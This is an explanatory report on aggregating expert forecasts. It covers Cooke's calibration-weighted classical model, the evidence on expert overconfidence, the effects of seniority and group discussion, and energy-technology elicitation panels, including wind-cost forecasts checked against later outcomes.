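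Correlated errors are hard to correct even when the correlation is known to exist. Kallen and Cooke tried a formula that adjusts for it. On the dispersion questions, its ranges were much too narrow and fitted the known answers far worse than a simple average did.

The answers alone also cannot reveal a shared error. If all eight biologists have watched the same flattering demonstration of the software, and it adds 15 points to each estimate, their average is 15 points too high but their answers are no more spread out than before. Close agreement may mean only that they have seen the same evidence.

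Adding a different kind of expert can therefore help much more than adding another similar one. In the panel of eight with r = 0.3, if the variance of each person's error is 1, the variance of the average is 0.388. Adding a ninth similar biologist lowers it to 0.378. Adding someone who is just as accurate, but whose errors are unrelated to the others', lowers it to 0.319. The funder would need a panel of 38 similar biologists to do as well. Even if the different expert's errors were typically twice as large, adding them would improve the average more than adding a ninth similar biologist.

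If the panel is made up of laboratory heads, a better ninth member might be someone who has studied how laboratories adopted earlier software. The benefit depends on that person's errors being unrelated to the others', which the funder cannot check in advance. Someone from another discipline whose opinion comes from the same demonstration would add little.

### Cooke's scores

All the averages so far give each expert the same weight. The classical model instead weights experts by two scores on their answers to seed questions, one for calibration and one for informativeness.

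To calculate the calibration score, the analyst first sorts the true answers into bins. An expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles divide the possible values for each question into four bins: below the 5% quantile, between the 5% quantile and the median, between the median and the 95% quantile, and above the 95% quantile. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into these bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time in the long run. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄, and the shares that the expert actually gets s₁ to s₄. Relative entropy measures how far apart the two sets of shares are:

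I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

It is zero when the shares match exactly, and an empty bin adds nothing to the sum. The analyst multiplies it by twice the number of seed questions, M. For a well-calibrated expert and a large M, the result follows a known curve, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a value drawn from this distribution would be at least as large as the expert's:

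calibration score = P(χ² with 3 degrees of freedom ≥ 2M × I(s, p))

A high score therefore means that a well-calibrated expert could easily have got similar results by chance, and a score near zero means this would be very unlikely.

Suppose one biologist answers ten seed questions and the true answers fall into the four bins 1, 4, 4 and 1 times. The shares are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, which give a relative entropy of 0.044. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.89, and the score is about 0.83. This is the highest possible score with ten questions, because ten answers cannot split exactly into 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Another biologist gets counts of 4, 2, 1 and 3, so seven of the ten true answers fall outside the biologist's ranges, when only one should. The relative entropy is 1.06, multiplying by 20 gives 21.1, and the score is about 0.0001.

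To calculate informativeness on each question, the analyst takes the range that covers every expert's quantiles, and the true answer if it is known, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of this background range that the expert's four bins take up, then

informativeness = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

and the analyst averages this over the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, Hanea and Nane calculate a score of 0.55 for quantiles of 30, 50 and 70, and 1.14 for quantiles of 40, 50 and 60, so halving the width roughly doubles the score. The true answer plays almost no part in this, and an expert can score highly just by giving narrow ranges. The score also depends on the rest of the panel, since one colleague's extreme answer stretches the background range and makes everyone else look more informative.

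The weight is the product of the two scores, provided the calibration score reaches a cut-off:

weight = calibration score × informativeness, or zero if the calibration score is below the cut-off

The analyst then divides each weight by the panel's total and uses the results to take a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. Calibration affects the weights far more than informativeness does, because informativeness usually varies by less than a factor of three within a panel, while calibration scores can vary by factors of thousands. Even if the second biologist's answers were three times as informative as the first's, the first would get more than 99.9% of the weight.

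The cut-off is meant to stop experts from gaining weight by giving ranges narrower than they believe. Cooke says the analyst can set it at a conventional level such as 0.05 or 0.01, at a level low enough to include everybody, or at whichever level gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. This last option typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. The method's supporters reply that the other experts' knowledge is usually present in the answers that receive weight, and that everyone still helps to set the background range. Even so, a decision-maker given a number from a panel of ten should ask how many of the ten received any weight.

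### What the scores assume

The calibration score treats the seed questions as independent. If a biologist has one mistaken belief about how long image analysis takes, and five of the ten questions depend on it, the score counts one mistake as five. It also counts an answer just outside the range the same as one that is wrong by a factor of ten.

Ten questions are also very few for a chi-square test. Statisticians often want an expected count of at least five in each bin before they rely on the test, but with ten questions the outer bins each have an expected count of only 0.5. Cooke accepts that ten questions can reveal only gross differences between experts, but defends the number as a compromise because the differences within panels are often large. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 when there is time. Their simulations show that the chi-square curve fits poorly with ten questions but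 well with a hundred.

An overconfident expert can escape notice when tested on ten questions. If an expert's 90% ranges contained the truth only 70% of the time, with misses equally likely to be high or low, the expert would still score above 0.05 about 70% of the time. If the ranges contained the truth only half the time, the expert would do so about a quarter of the time.

Small differences between good scores mean even less. Hanea and Nane describe an expert with bin counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1, and a second who gives the same answers except that four of the medians are exactly right. The convention is to count an exact hit as below the median, so the second expert's counts become 1, 6, 2 and 1 and the score drops from 0.83 to 0.39. Hanea and Nane advise against interpreting such a difference. But weights are proportional to scores, so the expert with the better medians would get roughly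 half as much weight as the first.

The method can also fail when all the experts do badly. If every calibration score is below about 0.0001, nearly all the weight may go to the least bad expert, and Hanea and Nane think equal weights are then a much better choice. Good scores on seed questions may not carry over to other questions, so the next section compares performance weights with equal weights in practice.

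### Whether to combine at all

Experts sometimes disagree because they have different models of how the world works. The biologist who expects a tenfold speed-up may think the software will predict structures well enough to replace the microscope. The other four may think every project will still need a microscope and the software will only speed up the analysis. All five may therefore consider the panel's average of 3.2 unlikely.

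That average could also lead to a bad decision. If the funder is deciding how many microscopes to buy, it should probably keep buying them if the four are right and stop if the fifth is right. Buying half as many would be wrong in both cases. The average also depends on who is invited. One more panel member who expected a tenfold speed-up would have raised the mean from 3.2 to 4.3, even with no new evidence about the software.

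Granger Morgan opposes combining experts' distributions unless a policy decision requires it. The alternative is to show the decision-maker the separate estimates. Hanea and colleagues consider this most relevant when different schools of thought lead to very different answers. The funder could work out its best decision under each biologist's estimate. If the decision is the same every time, the funder doesn't need to combine the estimates, and if it changes, the funder knows which disagreement it most needs to investigate.

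Aspinall describes a study of Britain's ageing dams in which engineers estimated how many days the slowest cases of internal erosion would take, from first detection, to make a dam fail. Their answers split into two schools of thought, and many engineers gave narrow ranges. Aspinall shows two combined estimates next to the individual ones, so readers can still see the split.

The argument for combining judgements is that somebody has to make a decision. A dam owner setting an inspection schedule must give some weight to each school of thought, and may do so without noticing, for instance by trusting the more persuasive engineer. A formula at least makes the weights visible. Averaging probabilities also keeps some record of the disagreement, because the combined curve has a peak for each school, although a reader who sees only the median will miss this. Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining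 probability distributions from experts in risk analysis*, suggest treating a combined distribution as a summary of current expert opinion, and think that no single method is best in all circumstances.

If the funder does need one number, it can ask all five biologists about the point they disagree on, which is how likely the software is to replace the microscope, and then how much faster projects would go in each case. Suppose they settle on a speed-up of 10 with replacement and 1.5 without. The expected speed-up is then about 2.4 if the chance of replacement is 10%, and about 4.1 if it is 30%. The biologists can argue about that probability directly, and the funder can revise it when the first laboratories try to work without a microscope.

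## Panels tested on questions with known answers

The funder cannot yet check the biologists' estimates of the speed-up, but it can check their answers to seed questions. Users of the classical model have done this for decades. In 2008 Cooke and Goossens released the results of the first 45 studies, which had panels of 4 to 77 experts and used between 5 and 55 seed questions. Later studies had more money and more uniform designs. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 studies from after 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions. By 2025 the full collection contained 107 panels (Cooke, 2025, *Wisdom or Madness*), with an average of 11 experts and 14 seed questions per panel.

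The questions come from the experts' own fields. For example, in a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention study of food poisoning, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' median estimates was 533, but averaging their probability distributions gave a median close to 200.

### Overconfidence

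Cooke reports that only 140 of the 530 experts (26%) had a calibration score above 0.05. A well-calibrated expert would nearly always score higher than that. Roughly 26% of experts would score above 0.05 if the typical expert's 90% ranges contained the true answer about half the time, based on the previous section's figures for a ten-question test.

Other evidence on professionals points to a similar figure. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) describes an earlier study in which people working in advertising, oil and money management answered questions about their own industries. Their 90% and 95% ranges usually contained the truth 40% to 60% of the time. In another study, currency experts gave 90% ranges for exchange rates a day or a week ahead, and these contained the actual rate between 40% and 56% of the time.

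McKenzie and colleagues then tested whether knowing more about a subject reduces overconfidence. They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals for 90% ranges on 40 questions. Half of the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth, which made them more likely to contain it, but they were also narrower, which cancelled out the gain.

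In a second experiment, both experts and novices wrongly expected the experts to be much less overconfident than the novices. A funder reading the biologists' ranges could easily make the same mistake. The biologists would still be worth asking, because their estimates should be closer to the truth than a layperson's.

*A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) analysed about 5,000 of the 90% ranges in the classical-model database and found that overconfidence differed significantly between studies, between experts and between questions. Organisers therefore can't correct for it simply by widening everyone's ranges by a standard amount.

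How organisers ask the question makes some difference. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence*, tested IDEA's four-step format and found that the resulting 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time. That is still too low, but they considered it a substantial improvement on earlier studies.

Averaging probabilities seems to help more. About three quarters of the individual experts failed the calibration test, but only 2 of the 49 averaged forecasts mentioned in the previous section did. Averaging can't help much when nearly everyone on the panel is wrong in the same way. In a study labelled "Spain", five experts answered ten questions, and their averaged forecast had a calibration score of about 0.00001. Weighting the experts by performance raised this only to about 0.00004.

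### The dispute over weights

Equal weights usually give reliable but wide ranges. Performance weights are meant to narrow the ranges without making them much less reliable. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared the two methods in 33 studies. Performance weights had the higher combined score, which is calibration multiplied by informativeness, in all but one study. However, this comparison gave performance weights an unfair advantage because the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to score the methods.

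Clemen had raised this problem in 2008 and proposed a fairer test. The analyst removes one seed question, sets the weights using the others, predicts the answer to the removed question, and repeats this for every question. Clemen tried it on 14 studies, and performance weights did better in 9. Chance alone would produce a result at least this good about a fifth of the time, so this was weak evidence of any advantage. Lin and Cheng later ran the same kind of test on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but it was no longer significant when they extended the test to 40.

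Cooke replied that Clemen's test is biased against performance weights, because removing a question takes credit away from whoever answered it well. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The two experts have done equally well, so they get equal weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one:

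combined chance of heads = (4/5 × 80%) + (1/5 × 20%) = 68%

So the forecast gives the removed tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head instead likewise lowers the forecast chance of a head. Over all ten tosses, the probability the forecasts assign to the actual results falls to about 1% of what it was.

Cooke is right about the bias, but it explains only part of the loss. If the analyst applied the 68% forecast to ten new tosses and again got five heads and five tails, the probability would still fall by half. That loss is real, because a single toss should not have changed the weights so much. Weights in actual panels are also sensitive. Colson and Cooke note that removing one seed question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more.

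In later tests, researchers hold back several questions at once. Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and test them on the remaining 20%. With ten seed questions, they use eight to set the weights and two to test them, then average the results over all 45 possible pairs. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. When Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies, performance weights did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result that lopsided would be less than one in a million.

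The advantage of performance weights comes from their narrower ranges. On the test questions, they had an average calibration score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Both are good scores, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, performance weights were about twice as informative, which corresponds to ranges about half as wide. In the combined score, the narrower ranges outweigh the lower calibration score, but a decision-maker who mainly wants to avoid surprises might reasonably prefer equal weights.

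A method that performs best on average can still give unstable results in a particular panel. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions, and Cooke and colleagues tried all 560 ways of using 13 of the questions to set the experts' weights. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions the analysts left out.

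The gain from performance weights also depends on having a well-calibrated expert on the panel. In studies where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, the combined score with performance weights was typically 2.1 times the score with equal weights. In the other studies, it was only 1.2 times the equal-weight score.

For a single best estimate, performance weights matter less. Averaging the experts' probabilities instead of their medians, as the previous section recommended, reduced the typical error by about 32%, and adding performance weights brought the reduction to about 39%. Even this extra improvement may be overstated, because the comparison used the same questions that had set the weights. If the funder wants only a best estimate, it can get most of the improvement by asking for ranges and averaging the probabilities, without writing any seed questions.

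### Skill, luck and the real question

Performance weights make sense only if high scorers are skilled rather than lucky. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly reassigning the real experts' answers to each seed question, creating imaginary experts whose answers came from a mix of people. They did this 1,000 times per panel. If the differences between experts were only luck, the real panels should have scored much like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels, while luck would produce only two or three such studies. They estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

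Lin and Wang were more sceptical in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*. They found that experts differed from one another less than questions did, and concluded that screening experts with seed questions would probably have a limited effect. Both findings can be true, because differences in skill may be real but hard to measure with ten questions if a person's results vary a lot from one question to the next.

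In Cooke's 2025 analysis, the question explained 40% of the variation in where the true answer fell within an expert's distribution, while the expert explained 8%. But the expert mattered more than the question for whether the true answer fell inside the expert's 90% range. Seed questions may therefore be more useful for identifying experts who judge their own uncertainty well than experts who give the best medians.

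These tests show that people who do well on some seed questions tend to do well on others, but none of the tests involves the question the panel was set up to answer. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not extend to the real target if the differences between experts came from something particular to the seed questions. Hanea and colleagues advise using seed questions that have the same format as the target and require the same kind of thinking, but say that little is known about what makes a good one. For the biologists, a question about how much an earlier program shortened projects would be a closer match than one about how long projects usually take. The funder would need measurements the biologists had not already seen, and there may not be many.

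### Seniority and reputation

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, examined whether experts' reputations are a good substitute for testing them, which takes effort. The study covered six workshops with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. After brief introductions, the participants privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well they expected each person, including themselves, to do on a set of factual questions. They then answered five to ten questions.

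Participants agreed closely about who the experts were. Their ratings of their own expertise had a correlation of 0.85 with the ratings others gave them, and the correlation was high even in workshops where most people had only just met. More experienced people got higher ratings in all six workshops, while publications and qualifications each had a statistically significant link with the ratings in only two.

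These ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. In the first round of answers, the six correlations between rating and accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39, and none was statistically significant. The workshops had only 13 to 25 participants each, so they could easily have missed a weak relationship. The average correlation, weighted by workshop size, is about 0.18, which would explain about 3% of the variation in accuracy.

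In most of the workshops, the group's average answers did at least as well as those of its most highly rated member. The comparison was a little unfair, because Burgman and colleagues used the group's answers from after a discussion and the individual's from before it.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) found much the same when 76 people predicted conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the commercial catch of coral trout. Neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge predicted accuracy. Participants also nominated people they considered experts, but these did not include the most accurate and best-calibrated participants.

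Men also received more nominations than women, 85 to 37. Yet the women's 80% ranges typically contained the truth 81% of the time, compared with 61% for the men's. The women's ranges were slightly wider, and their best estimates were slightly more accurate. Hemming and colleagues did not know how many men and women work in the field, so they could not say whether the nominations were biased.

Experience does help in some kinds of work. *The Scientific Basis and Advantage of Human Experiential Assessment* reports that people with longer careers graded the quality of a fruit used in Chinese medicine more accurately. Burgman and colleagues also cite weather forecasters, who improve with practice because they find out the next day whether they were right. A senior biologist may have decades of laboratory experience but almost no feedback on predictions about new software. In the University of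 Cambridge's *Experts Only*, Mark Burgman and William Sutherland conclude that testing is the only way to tell good experts from poor ones.

### Whether discussion helps

The reef study, the source of the starfish example in an earlier section, also tested the IDEA protocol. Hemming and colleagues randomly divided the 76 participants into eight groups, whose members exchanged anonymous comments by email between the two rounds of estimates. Eighteen people dropped out before the second round.

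Of the 58 who stayed, 44 changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of those became more accurate overall. The groups' averaged 80% ranges typically contained the truth 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% afterwards, close to the 80% expected with perfect calibration. The groups' best estimates improved much less. When a group's best estimate changed, it typically moved closer to the truth only 52% of the time.

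Some of the largest individual gains came from correcting simple mistakes. One participant had entered 60 for the density of starfish and changed it to 0.6. Another had thought the reef was near a different town. Discussion may be especially useful when a question is easy to misread, although better wording could prevent some of these errors.

Burgman and colleagues likewise found that average accuracy improved after discussion in all six workshops. But neither study included a group that answered twice without seeing anyone else's estimates, so people might have improved just by thinking about the questions again. There is even less evidence for SHELF's group judgements. Hanea and colleagues cite one study, with three experts, in which the group's judgement was better than any of the three initial estimates.

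The reef study supports using small panels. Groups of five to nine people were usually more accurate than the typical individual, and averaging the answers of all 58 people was no better than averaging those of one small group.

### Anchoring and availability

O'Hagan's census experiment, described earlier, showed that a number in a question can pull people's answers towards it. In the reef study, people also seemed to anchor on their own first answers. In the second round, the typical participant changed only 3 of 13 best estimates and 7 of 13 ranges. When individuals changed a best estimate, they moved closer to the truth about two thirds of the time, so some might have done better by revising more. Collecting the first estimates in private keeps people from anchoring on a colleague's number, but they can still anchor on their own.

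There is less evidence on the availability heuristic. SHELF's evidence dossier is a sensible precaution, but organisers don't know how much it helps. Hanea and colleagues say it is still an open question whether debiasing works at all. A useful experiment would give a dossier to a randomly chosen half of a large group and compare the two halves' accuracy.

### Deference and personal stakes

Burgman's workshops suggest why deference is a problem. People can rank one another after introductions lasting about a minute, but the ranking is a poor predictor of who will be accurate. If junior biologists adjust their estimates to match a famous colleague's, the panel loses independent information and gains very little. Private estimates prevent this in the first round. Hemming and colleagues saw little sign of groupthink in the second round, when the comments were anonymous, but they did not compare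 this with an open meeting, so how much anonymity helps is unknown.

People may also be too optimistic about their own field. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* compared forecasts by researchers with expertise specific to a study and researchers with more general expertise. The specialists gave a probability of at least 75% in 63% of their forecasts, compared with 51% for the others. They were also slightly less accurate, though that difference could be due to chance. The specialists' optimism could come from wishful thinking, or from knowing more about the successes in their own area.

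Seed questions might not expose this bias. A biologist who owns shares in the software company has no reason to distort an answer about how long past projects took. They could earn a high score, receive most of the weight, and then give an inflated estimate of what the software will do. If the biologist declares the shares, the funder can at least check how much the result depends on that person, for example by recalculating it without the biologist's answers.

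### Like-minded panels

The shared errors described in the previous section also appear in larger collections of panels. Cooke's 2025 analysis covered 40 panels, each with at least ten experts and ten seed questions. The average correlation between experts, based on where the truth fell in each person's distribution, was 0.39. If we apply this figure roughly to the formula for correlated errors, a panel of 11 would be worth only about 2.2 independent experts.

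Agreement within a panel is also a poor sign that the panel is right. Cooke measured agreement in another sense, as how often an expert's 90% ranges caught or missed the truth on the same questions as their colleagues' ranges. The experts who agreed most with the others tended to have the best calibration scores in panels that were well calibrated overall, and the worst in badly calibrated panels. An organiser who sees ten similar answers cannot know whether the panel is well calibrated without checking some of the answers.

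It is harder to show that recruiting a more varied panel improves accuracy. In the same data, panels whose members disagreed more about whether the truth was high or low had better-calibrated experts, but their average estimates had larger percentage errors. Both relationships were fairly weak, and a few very large errors dominated the averages. Inviting people with different backgrounds is still sensible because the errors in existing panels are so similar, but nobody can yet say how much it improves accuracy.

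### Asking the same expert twice

An expert's answer can also vary from one occasion to the next. In the study of medicinal fruit, people with longer careers gave more reproducible grades. Cooke and colleagues mention tiredness and distraction as possible causes of random variation during an elicitation.

This matters when an organisation surveys the same few people every year. If their average estimate of a tool's effect rises from 1.5 to 1.7, some or all of the change may be noise. The organisers could estimate the noise by repeating the question a few weeks later, before the tool or evidence has changed much, and comparing the answers.

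## Energy panels: what research spending will buy

The ten biologists are invented, but researchers have asked real panels much the same question: how much better will a technology get if a government spends more on research into it? They have asked it most systematically about energy. Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues, in *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies* (2018), review more than twenty such studies, on subjects including solar power, nuclear reactors, fuels made from plants, and carbon capture, which traps the carbon dioxide that a power plant would otherwise release.

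### The standard design

The organisers pick a quantity and a future year, such as the cost of solar electricity in 2030. They describe two or three levels of public research funding and often ask each expert for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the cost at each level. Some organisers instead name a target cost and ask how likely it is to be met at each level. The difference between an expert's answers at low and high funding is their estimate of what the extra money would buy.

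Energy panels often estimate the levelised cost, which is the total cost of building and running a power plant divided by the energy it produces over its lifetime. Decision-makers can use this figure directly, but it depends on economics as well as engineering, and a physicist who understands solar cells may know little about the price of installing them. Organisers at Harvard therefore asked their solar experts about separate parts of the system, such as the cost and lifetime of its electronics, and calculated the levelised cost themselves.

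In five of the studies, the organisers did not specify a research budget, so each expert had to guess future budgets as well as future costs. Two experts could agree about the engineering and still give different answers. Organisers who did specify budgets chose very different ones. For solar research, "high" funding meant $342 million a year in a study by FEEM, an Italian research foundation, and $4.09 billion a year in Harvard's. Very few organisers asked what would happen after deep cuts, although a government short of money would also want to know this.

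### From an elicited cost to a benefit

*Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence* (Nemet, Anadón and Verdolini, 2016) combined estimates of 2030 energy costs from 169 experts on 16 panels. According to a summary by Verdolini and colleagues, the median estimated cost was roughly 4% lower for solar power and 1% lower for nuclear power with high funding than with low funding.

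To see what 4% might be worth, suppose a government doubles its solar research budget from $171 million to $342 million a year for 20 years. (These are FEEM's low and high levels.) Without the extra research, solar electricity would cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour at the end of that period, and with it, 9.6 cents. The country then builds solar plants for ten years. Each year's plants generate 20 billion kilowatt-hours a year for 25 years, so together they generate 5,000 billion:

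saving = 5,000 billion kilowatt-hours × $0.004 = $20 billion

extra research spending = 20 years × $171 million = $3.4 billion

The government pays for the research decades before most of the savings arrive, so the programme is less of a bargain than it looks. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the savings are worth about $3.4 billion at the start of the programme and the spending about $2.1 billion. The programme then breaks even if the research lowers the cost by about 2.5%. Two experts who expect reductions of 4% and 2% would therefore disagree about whether to fund it, even though their cost forecasts would be almost identical.

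This is an illustration, not an estimate of the real return. The 4% comes from panels in which the high funding level was between two and nearly thirty times the low one, so it does not measure the effect of doubling a budget. A government should also compare average costs where it can, because a small chance of a breakthrough may be very valuable but hardly change the median. Experts did expect research to improve the best outcomes. In Nemet's analysis, higher funding lowered the 10% quantile for every technology, although the effect for carbon capture, which had the fewest answers, could have been due to chance.

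The experts also expected diminishing returns, with each further increase in funding lowering costs by less. Verdolini and colleagues point out that the spending can still be justified, since a smaller gain can exceed its cost.

Research spending changed the forecasts very little compared with how uncertain the experts were. The gap between an expert's 10% and 90% quantiles averaged 87% of the median, so a 4% reduction would be hard to notice. More funding did not consistently narrow that gap. It made the solar experts about 7% less certain and the biofuel experts about 13% more certain. If these experts are right, a government that funds research hoping to learn soon which technology will prove best may be disappointed.

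### The National Research Council's panels

A harder problem is deciding what would have happened without the government's money. The National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, used six panels of about eight people to assess research programmes at the US Department of Energy (DOE) for its *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE* (2007).

Each panel met twice in late 2005. DOE staff presented their budgets, goals and expected benefits, and the panel then built a decision tree, a diagram of possible outcomes with a probability on each branch. The branches covered how well the technology would work, when it would be ready and whether the market would accept it. The panel valued the outcomes under three scenarios for the world economy, one of which had high oil and gas prices and another limits on carbon emissions. It calculated the programme's benefit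 as

benefit = expected value with DOE support − expected value without DOE support

This procedure produced one tree per panel, so the tree does not show how much the members disagreed. The university studies, by contrast, kept each expert's answers separate.

The carbon capture and storage programme shows how much depends on the second term. An earlier panel valued it at $35 billion, and the 2007 panel at $3.5 billion. In its report, published by the National Academies, the 2007 panel attributes the difference mainly to its own fuller treatment of competing technologies and of what would happen without DOE.

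Two panels could agree on what a technology would be worth and how likely it is to work with DOE support, yet differ tenfold on the value of funding it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the technology would be worth $50 billion if it worked, and both panels give it a 70% chance with DOE support. If the first panel assumes that nobody else would develop it, the programme is worth 70% of $50 billion, or $35 billion. If the second thinks that private companies and other governments would give it a 63% chance anyway, DOE adds only seven percentage points, worth $3.5 billion.

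Several panels thought a programme had very little chance of meeting its technical goals on schedule. DOE had assumed that the programmes would meet their goals when it calculated its own benefit figures. The National Research Council adds that a programme that succeeds late or only partly can still bring large benefits, so a low probability of meeting the official goal is not by itself a reason to cancel it.

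The Council's method estimates the value of a whole programme. It does not show what an extra $10 million would buy, which a budget office often needs to know. The programme with the best overall ratio of benefits to costs may not make the best use of more money. Asking experts about several levels of funding, as the university groups did, gives a better idea of what the extra money would achieve.

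### Who took part, and how they answered

The studies that Verdolini and colleagues reviewed used 3 to 163 experts each, with an average of 18. The 16 panels that Nemet and colleagues combined came from four groups: the University of Massachusetts (UMass), Harvard, FEEM and Carnegie Mellon University. "Remote" means that the experts answered online or by post.

| Technology | UMass | Harvard | FEEM | Carnegie Mellon |
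|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 4, in person | 25, remote | 30, remote | 12, in person |
| Solar power | 3, in person | 9, remote | 13, in person | 18, in person |
| Electricity from plants | 4, in person | 7, remote | 16, in person | none |
| Biofuels | 3, in person | 8, remote | 15, in person | none |
| Carbon capture | 3, in person | 8, remote | none | none |

In a panel of three or four experts, one unusual answer can decide the result. Assuming low research funding, one of the four UMass nuclear experts gave a median estimate of 78 cents per kilowatt-hour for the cost of building a reactor, spread over the electricity it would produce. Only one other nuclear or solar expert in the 16 panels gave any figure above 35 cents. Even if the other three UMass experts had all said zero, the mean of the four medians would have been almost 20 cents.

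Panels on the same technology also gave substantially different forecasts, especially for electricity generated from plant matter. Verdolini and colleagues attribute this to differences in design, including the choice of experts and the wording of the questions. A government that commissioned only one panel would not see this source of uncertainty.

Nemet and colleagues found that experts who answered in person gave ranges about 33% wider than those who answered remotely, after adjusting for technology, funding level and type of expert. Experts are usually overconfident, so the wider ranges are probably an improvement. The organisers of the remote panels had tried hard to widen their experts' ranges. In Harvard's online nuclear survey, for example, they included a training module on overconfidence, asked for the extremes before the median, and told the experts to imagine how the truth could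 fall outside their ranges.

The extra width came from lower best-case costs, not higher worst-case ones. Nemet and colleagues infer that a good interviewer gets people to consider technical possibilities they would otherwise overlook. They also acknowledge that people who agree to a long interview may already take a broader view.

The table suggests another explanation, because Harvard questioned all its experts remotely and ran the only remote panel for every technology except nuclear power. For those four technologies, any effect of answering remotely is hard to separate from the effects of whatever else Harvard did differently. Nemet and colleagues recommend an experiment that randomly assigns experts to one format or the other, which would settle this.

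Experts' answers also differed somewhat depending on where they worked. Academics gave ranges about 12% wider than industry experts did, mostly because of the nuclear experts. Academics were more optimistic than industry experts about the best case for nuclear power and carbon capture, and more pessimistic about biofuels. Government experts were also more optimistic about nuclear power and more pessimistic about biofuels. The three groups gave similar answers for solar power. European experts gave ranges about 12% narrower than Americans did, and most of that difference came from biofuels.

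Across the five technologies, industry experts did not consistently promote their own technology, nor did academics consistently exaggerate what research can do. Nemet and colleagues suggest that experts base their judgements on what they have seen. Nuclear companies in Europe and the United States had built few reactors in recent decades, while solar companies had built a great deal. Since organisers cannot predict which group will be more optimistic, they should invite people from all three groups. Just over half of the studies that Verdolini and colleagues reviewed did so.

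### Wind costs after five years

Enough time has passed to compare some of these forecasts with actual costs. The comparison cannot directly test the estimated return to research, because only one level of funding ever happens. If an expert predicted 10 cents with low funding and 9.6 cents with high funding, and the cost turned out to be 5 cents, the 4% difference might still be right. But an error that large would suggest the expert had misunderstood what drives costs, which is a reason to doubt the 4% too.

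In 2015, Wiser, Jenni and colleagues asked 163 wind specialists for low, median and high forecasts of wind energy costs (*Expert Elicitation Survey on Future Wind Energy Costs*, 2016). Each specialist saw only a 10% chance that costs would fall below their low forecast. Wiser, Rand and colleagues later compared these forecasts with cost estimates for the first five years (*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, 2021). From 2014 to 2019, the levelised cost of wind power fell by 28% to 36% on land and by 28% to 49% at sea, depending on the source. Both declines were far larger than the typical expert had predicted even in the low forecast.

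The organisers had told the experts to ignore changes in interest rates and in the prices of materials such as steel, and both fell. Allowing for this narrows the gap by only perhaps 5% of the cost of onshore wind. Wiser and colleagues think the experts also underestimated how far competitive auctions would push prices down. The experts correctly identified larger turbines as the most important source of savings, but they expected the growth to take longer. By 2019, turbines had grown by 44% to 48% of the amount forecast for 2014 to 2030, in less than a third of the time.

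This panel was large, with 163 people, but nearly all of them still overestimated costs. For offshore wind, those whom the organisers had identified beforehand as leading experts were more accurate than the rest. For onshore wind, the more accurate experts tended to have broad knowledge of the whole industry or of several regions. Accuracy did not depend on whether someone worked in industry, government or a university. The more accurate experts had also given lower costs and wider ranges than their colleagues. But when almost everyone guesses too high, any optimist will score well, and five years of data from one industry cannot show whether these people had more insight or were just more hopeful.

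Extending the historical trend would have been no more accurate than asking the experts. Such forecasts often use a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time the total amount ever built doubles. For onshore wind, the long-term rate was 10% to 20%, but between 2014 and 2019 it was 35% to 46%. Offshore costs had risen between 2000 and 2014, so extending the trend would probably have predicted a further rise, whereas the experts correctly predicted a fall.

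Wiser and colleagues surveyed 140 experts in 2020 with a revised questionnaire. In 2015 they had supplied a figure for the current cost, which experts could accept or change, and which may have anchored their answers. In 2020 the experts had to give their own figure, and they also answered new questions about the sites and projects they had in mind. They forecast that costs would fall by 37% to 49% by 2050, a similar percentage to before but from a much lower starting point. The typical forecast of the 2050 cost was therefore lower than the one made in 2015, by 43% for wind on land and 54% for turbines fixed to the seabed.

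The experts in effect accepted that costs were lower than expected, then predicted much the same rate of progress as before. That could be sensible if the rapid fall in costs was a one-off, but they may also be underestimating progress again. Either way, a change this large in five years suggests that the original ranges were too narrow.

### Experts compared with models

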